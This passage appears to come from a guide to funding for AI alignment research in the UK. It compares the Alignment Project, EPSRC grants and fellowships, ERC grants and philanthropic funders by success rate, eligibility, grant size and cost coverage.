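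### The first round's results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government.

| Stage | Number | Share of all applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
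| Expressions of interest | over 800 | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | about 13% |
| Funded | 60 | about 7.5% |

Only one in eight applicants was shortlisted to write a full application, and about 59% of those won a grant, so the short form was by far the harder stage. This limited how much a pilot could help, because its cost figures and tested materials are most useful in a full application. To help an applicant get shortlisted, the pilot had to strengthen the short form, which consisted of about 1,200 words and a list of five outputs.

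AISI's page for the fund says the first round awarded over £27 million, an average of more than £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. In February, AISI had described the £27 million as the money available and still expected to hold a second round, so it was not yet clear whether the first 60 projects would receive all of it. If the first round had spent only the £15 million announced at launch, the average would have been £250,000.

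One of the winning projects shows how earlier work can lead to a larger grant. Eva Silverstein and a colleague had already developed Energy Conserving Descent, a method for training AI systems that is intended to make the outcome more predictable. Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, will use the grant to test the method at a larger scale. They will also extend the earlier work by studying whether the method can steer training towards safer outcomes.

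### The case for applying directly

Many teams had good reason to skip the pilot and apply directly to the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute told applicants that asking for more money would not lower their chances if they justified the amount. It does not seem to have published success rates by grant size, so outsiders can't check whether this was true.

AISI welcomed people the Challenge Fund had turned down, as well as those only starting to explore alignment. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. They are very senior researchers, though, so their success is weak evidence of the chances of someone new to research.

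Small grants weren't much easier to win either. The success rate for the Systemic AI Safety Grants was one in 15, slightly below the Alignment Project's. The two schemes attracted different applicants, so the rates don't prove that the larger grant was easier to get. But a team that planned to win a seed grant before applying for a larger one would have had a low chance of success at each stage.

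But AISI warned that applicants with no delivered work in the field could struggle to pass the capacity criterion, however good their idea. A pilot can build a track record, but so can a small replication of a published experiment, which may not need a grant. Joining a team with a stronger record would also have helped.

Applicants lost little if AISI rejected them. They received no individual feedback, but they could revise the proposal for a future round, as long as they didn't submit an exact copy. Applying directly was probably the better choice for anyone who already had relevant published work.

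### UKRI routes for AI safety research

Within UKRI, EPSRC is the natural funder for technical AI safety. Its standard research grants have no limit on value or length, according to the University of Cambridge's *EPSRC standard research grant, Nov 2023* (2023). UKRI's *Find the right funding for you* explains that these grants also fund feasibility studies and have no closing dates. A team could therefore write one application for a larger project that begins with the pilot and has a clear point for deciding whether to continue.

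The lead applicant must work at a UK research organisation that EPSRC accepts. Non-profits that EPSRC doesn't accept and collaborators abroad would normally join as project partners.

Expert reviewers assess applications first, and those with enough support go to a panel. EPSRC funded 36% of applications in 2020–21 and 26% in 2022–23, according to Times Higher Education's *UK research council success rates fall as budgets tighten*. The rate may have fallen since, but even half the 2022–23 rate would be well above the Alignment Project's.

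#### A large pilot can close off the new investigator award

EPSRC's new investigator award helps early-career academics set up their own research groups. It has no upper limit on value and typically lasts one to three years. Under the rules in UKRI's *EPSRC new investigator award*, academics can't apply if they have led a single award worth more than £175,000 at full economic cost, so leading a pilot grant above that amount would rule them out.

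A £200,000 Challenge Fund grant would have been over the limit. The £160,000 budget in the earlier example might have been too. If the host's real overheads were £55,000 rather than the £22,000 the grant covered, its full economic cost would be £193,000. An applicant in that position should ask EPSRC which figure counts towards the limit before accepting the grant.

Hiring a postdoc for a pilot can also cause trouble, because the award excludes people who have supervised postdoctoral staff for more than 12 months in total. Supervising one postdoc for eight months would use up two-thirds of that limit.

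The new investigator application must also be the researcher's first to EPSRC as project lead. Leading even an unsuccessful bid to another EPSRC call can rule the researcher out. The exceptions are bids rejected at an outline stage, money passed on by an EPSRC-funded hub, and calls explicitly marked as not affecting eligibility.

EPSRC also refuses uninvited resubmissions of projects that have already gone to UKRI "or any other funder". Read literally, this rule covers proposals that AISI has turned down. A team that plans to try both funders should ask EPSRC how much the project has to change between applications. New pilot results might justify a substantially different proposal, but the team shouldn't assume they will.

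#### Fellowships and themed calls

Fellowships can suit researchers without a permanent post. The UK government's *Mathematical Sciences Early Independence Fellowship* notice sets no limit on years since the PhD and doesn't require a permanent job, so the fellowship could work for a postdoc in the more theoretical parts of alignment. UKRI's *EPSRC open plus fellowship, May 2023* offered fellowships of up to five years in any area that EPSRC funds. Unsuccessful bids for an EPSRC Open Fellowship or a UKRI Future Leaders Fellowship don't count as a researcher's first application, so it makes sense to try for one of those before a new investigator award.

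In November 2026 UKRI announced its most recent AI fellowships, with more than £39 million in funding for 20 Turing AI Fellows. However, 17 of the 20 came through a scheme for experts in other disciplines who want to use AI in their research.

Some themed calls are closer to AI safety. One on explainable AI, which studies how to help people understand the reasons for a system's outputs, closed on 20 October 2026. UKERC's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists a total of £12.05 million and a maximum award of £602,500. The call asked for speculative, high-risk research, so a proposal didn't need to look low-risk, though a pilot could still show that the methods worked.

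A similar call, the UK government's *Transformative sustainable AI technologies*, requires projects to start on 1 February 2027 and finish within 24 months, so a team still waiting for pilot results couldn't simply postpone the start.

UKRI's *Future research and innovation funding opportunities* lists planned calls by month and is due for an update this December. UKRI expects to keep standard calls open for at least eight weeks. That is longer than the Alignment Project's six weeks, but too short to run most pilots.

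#### Pauses and reforms in 2026

Times Higher Education's *Three UK research councils suspend funding opportunities* reported in January 2026 that schemes at the medical, biological and engineering councils had stopped taking applications. EPSRC, the engineering council, paused only its programme grants for large research programmes in energy, manufacturing and quantum technologies. UKRI said that AI remained open to applications.

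All the paused schemes had reopened by August, according to UKRI's *Pauses to funding opportunities*. UKRI is removing fixed deadlines from its applicant-led grants because they cause surges in applications. Anyone running a pilot can then apply when the results are ready. UKRI also plans to raise its budget for curiosity-driven research from £821 million in 2027–28 to £866 million in 2029–30. That is about 2.7% a year, so inflation could absorb most or all of the increase.

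### What the funders would pay on a £500,000 project

UKRI normally pays 80% of full economic cost, while the Alignment Project paid 100% of eligible costs. On a £500,000 project, the difference could be about £100,000, depending largely on overheads.

Suppose the £500,000 consists of £300,000 for staff, £150,000 for overheads and £50,000 for computing, travel and other direct costs. AISI's quicker option allowed overheads of 20% of staff costs, or £60,000 here. The ERC pays eligible direct costs plus a flat 25% for overheads.

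| Funder | Grant | Left for the host to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UKRI | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| Alignment Project, 20% overheads | £410,000 | £90,000 |
| ERC | £437,500 | £62,500 |
| Alignment Project, host's own overheads accepted in full | £500,000 | nothing |

With the quicker option, the Alignment Project would have paid only £10,000 more than UKRI. A university should therefore compare how much it would have to contribute itself, as well as the funders' percentages. UKRI doesn't require hosts to contribute more than the standard 20%, and tells reviewers not to give credit for any extra.

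### When does an ERC grant make sense?

ERC grants are large and last up to five years, and they suit a researcher who has a broad question as well as a promising pilot. The limits, which have been the same for years, are normally €1.5 million for a Starting Grant, €2 million for a Consolidator Grant and €2.5 million for an Advanced Grant. The ERC can add money for needs such as major equipment or fieldwork.

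UK universities win ERC Starting Grants. The University of Southampton's *From AI authoritarianism to melting glaciers* (2026) announced four in September, worth nearly €7.5 million in total. They average almost €1.9 million, more than the normal limit, so at least some must include extra money.

In the 2026 calls, Starting Grant applicants needed to be two to seven years past their PhD, and Consolidator applicants seven to twelve, with extensions for career breaks such as parental leave. Advanced Grants had no such limit and were for researchers with a strong record over the past decade. The ERC can change its rules in each annual work programme, so applicants should check the one for their own call.

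About 11% to 12% of ERC applications succeeded in the main rounds decided in 2025. Under the 2026 rules, people who failed at the first step had to miss one or two annual calls, depending on their score, so a researcher close to the end of an eligibility window might not get another chance. This is a better reason to run a pilot first than anything in the Alignment Project's rules.

The ERC chooses projects on scientific excellence alone. Its reviewers look for an ambitious, original question and a researcher capable of answering it. They also consider feasibility, which pilot results help show. However, a proposal that only enlarges the pilot may not seem ambitious enough.

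One of the Southampton projects has the breadth the ERC looks for. Daniel Devine, a political scientist, will use surveys, focus groups and experiments to develop a theory of whether, when and how political trust increases support for costly policies. An ERC version of the debate project would need similar breadth. It might study when people can judge correctly between experts who know more than they do, with the pilot as evidence that the team can run such experiments.

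UK hosts can receive ERC grants because the UK joined Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that funds them, in 2024. The programme ends in 2027, and the UK will need a new agreement to take part in its successor. Researchers whose pilots will finish in 2027 or later should check that UK hosts will still be eligible before planning around an ERC bid.

### Philanthropic grants and the options compared

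Philanthropic funders often decide faster than research councils and can support people whom UKRI won't accept as leads. But their alignment funding has been small compared with the Alignment Project's. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its spending may have changed a lot since then.

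Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million this autumn through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for governance research on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. The first application form should take under an hour for someone who already has a project idea, which is a good reason not to spend months on a pilot first. Applicants who met the 23 October deadline should have a final decision by 18 December.

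The Foresight Institute's grants are smaller and better suited to paying for the pilot itself. ARIA is another possibility. In September 2026 its *Funded projects* page listed funding as open in two relevant programmes, Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust.

| Funder | Size | Duration | Who may lead | Time to decision | Use of pilot results | Early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
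| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | 6 to 24 months recommended | universities, non-profits and companies in any country | 8 to 10 weeks planned | feasibility and track record | closed |
| EPSRC standard grant | no limit | no limit | researchers at eligible UK organisations | no fixed time | feasibility | no closing date |
| EPSRC new investigator award | no limit | typically 1 to 3 years | first-time EPSRC leads in the UK | no fixed time | feasibility, but an award over £175,000 disqualifies | no closing date |
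| ERC | normally up to €1.5 million to €2.5 million | up to 5 years | researchers with a host in the EU or an associated country | close to a year | feasibility, in support of a broader question | annual calls |
| Astralis Foundation | mostly $100,000 to $2 million | – | researchers, writers, builders and conveners | up to 8 weeks | an idea is enough for the first form | closed 23 October |
| Foresight Institute | typically $30,000 to $100,000 | – | individuals, teams and organisations | about 3 months | could pay for the pilot | closed 31 October |
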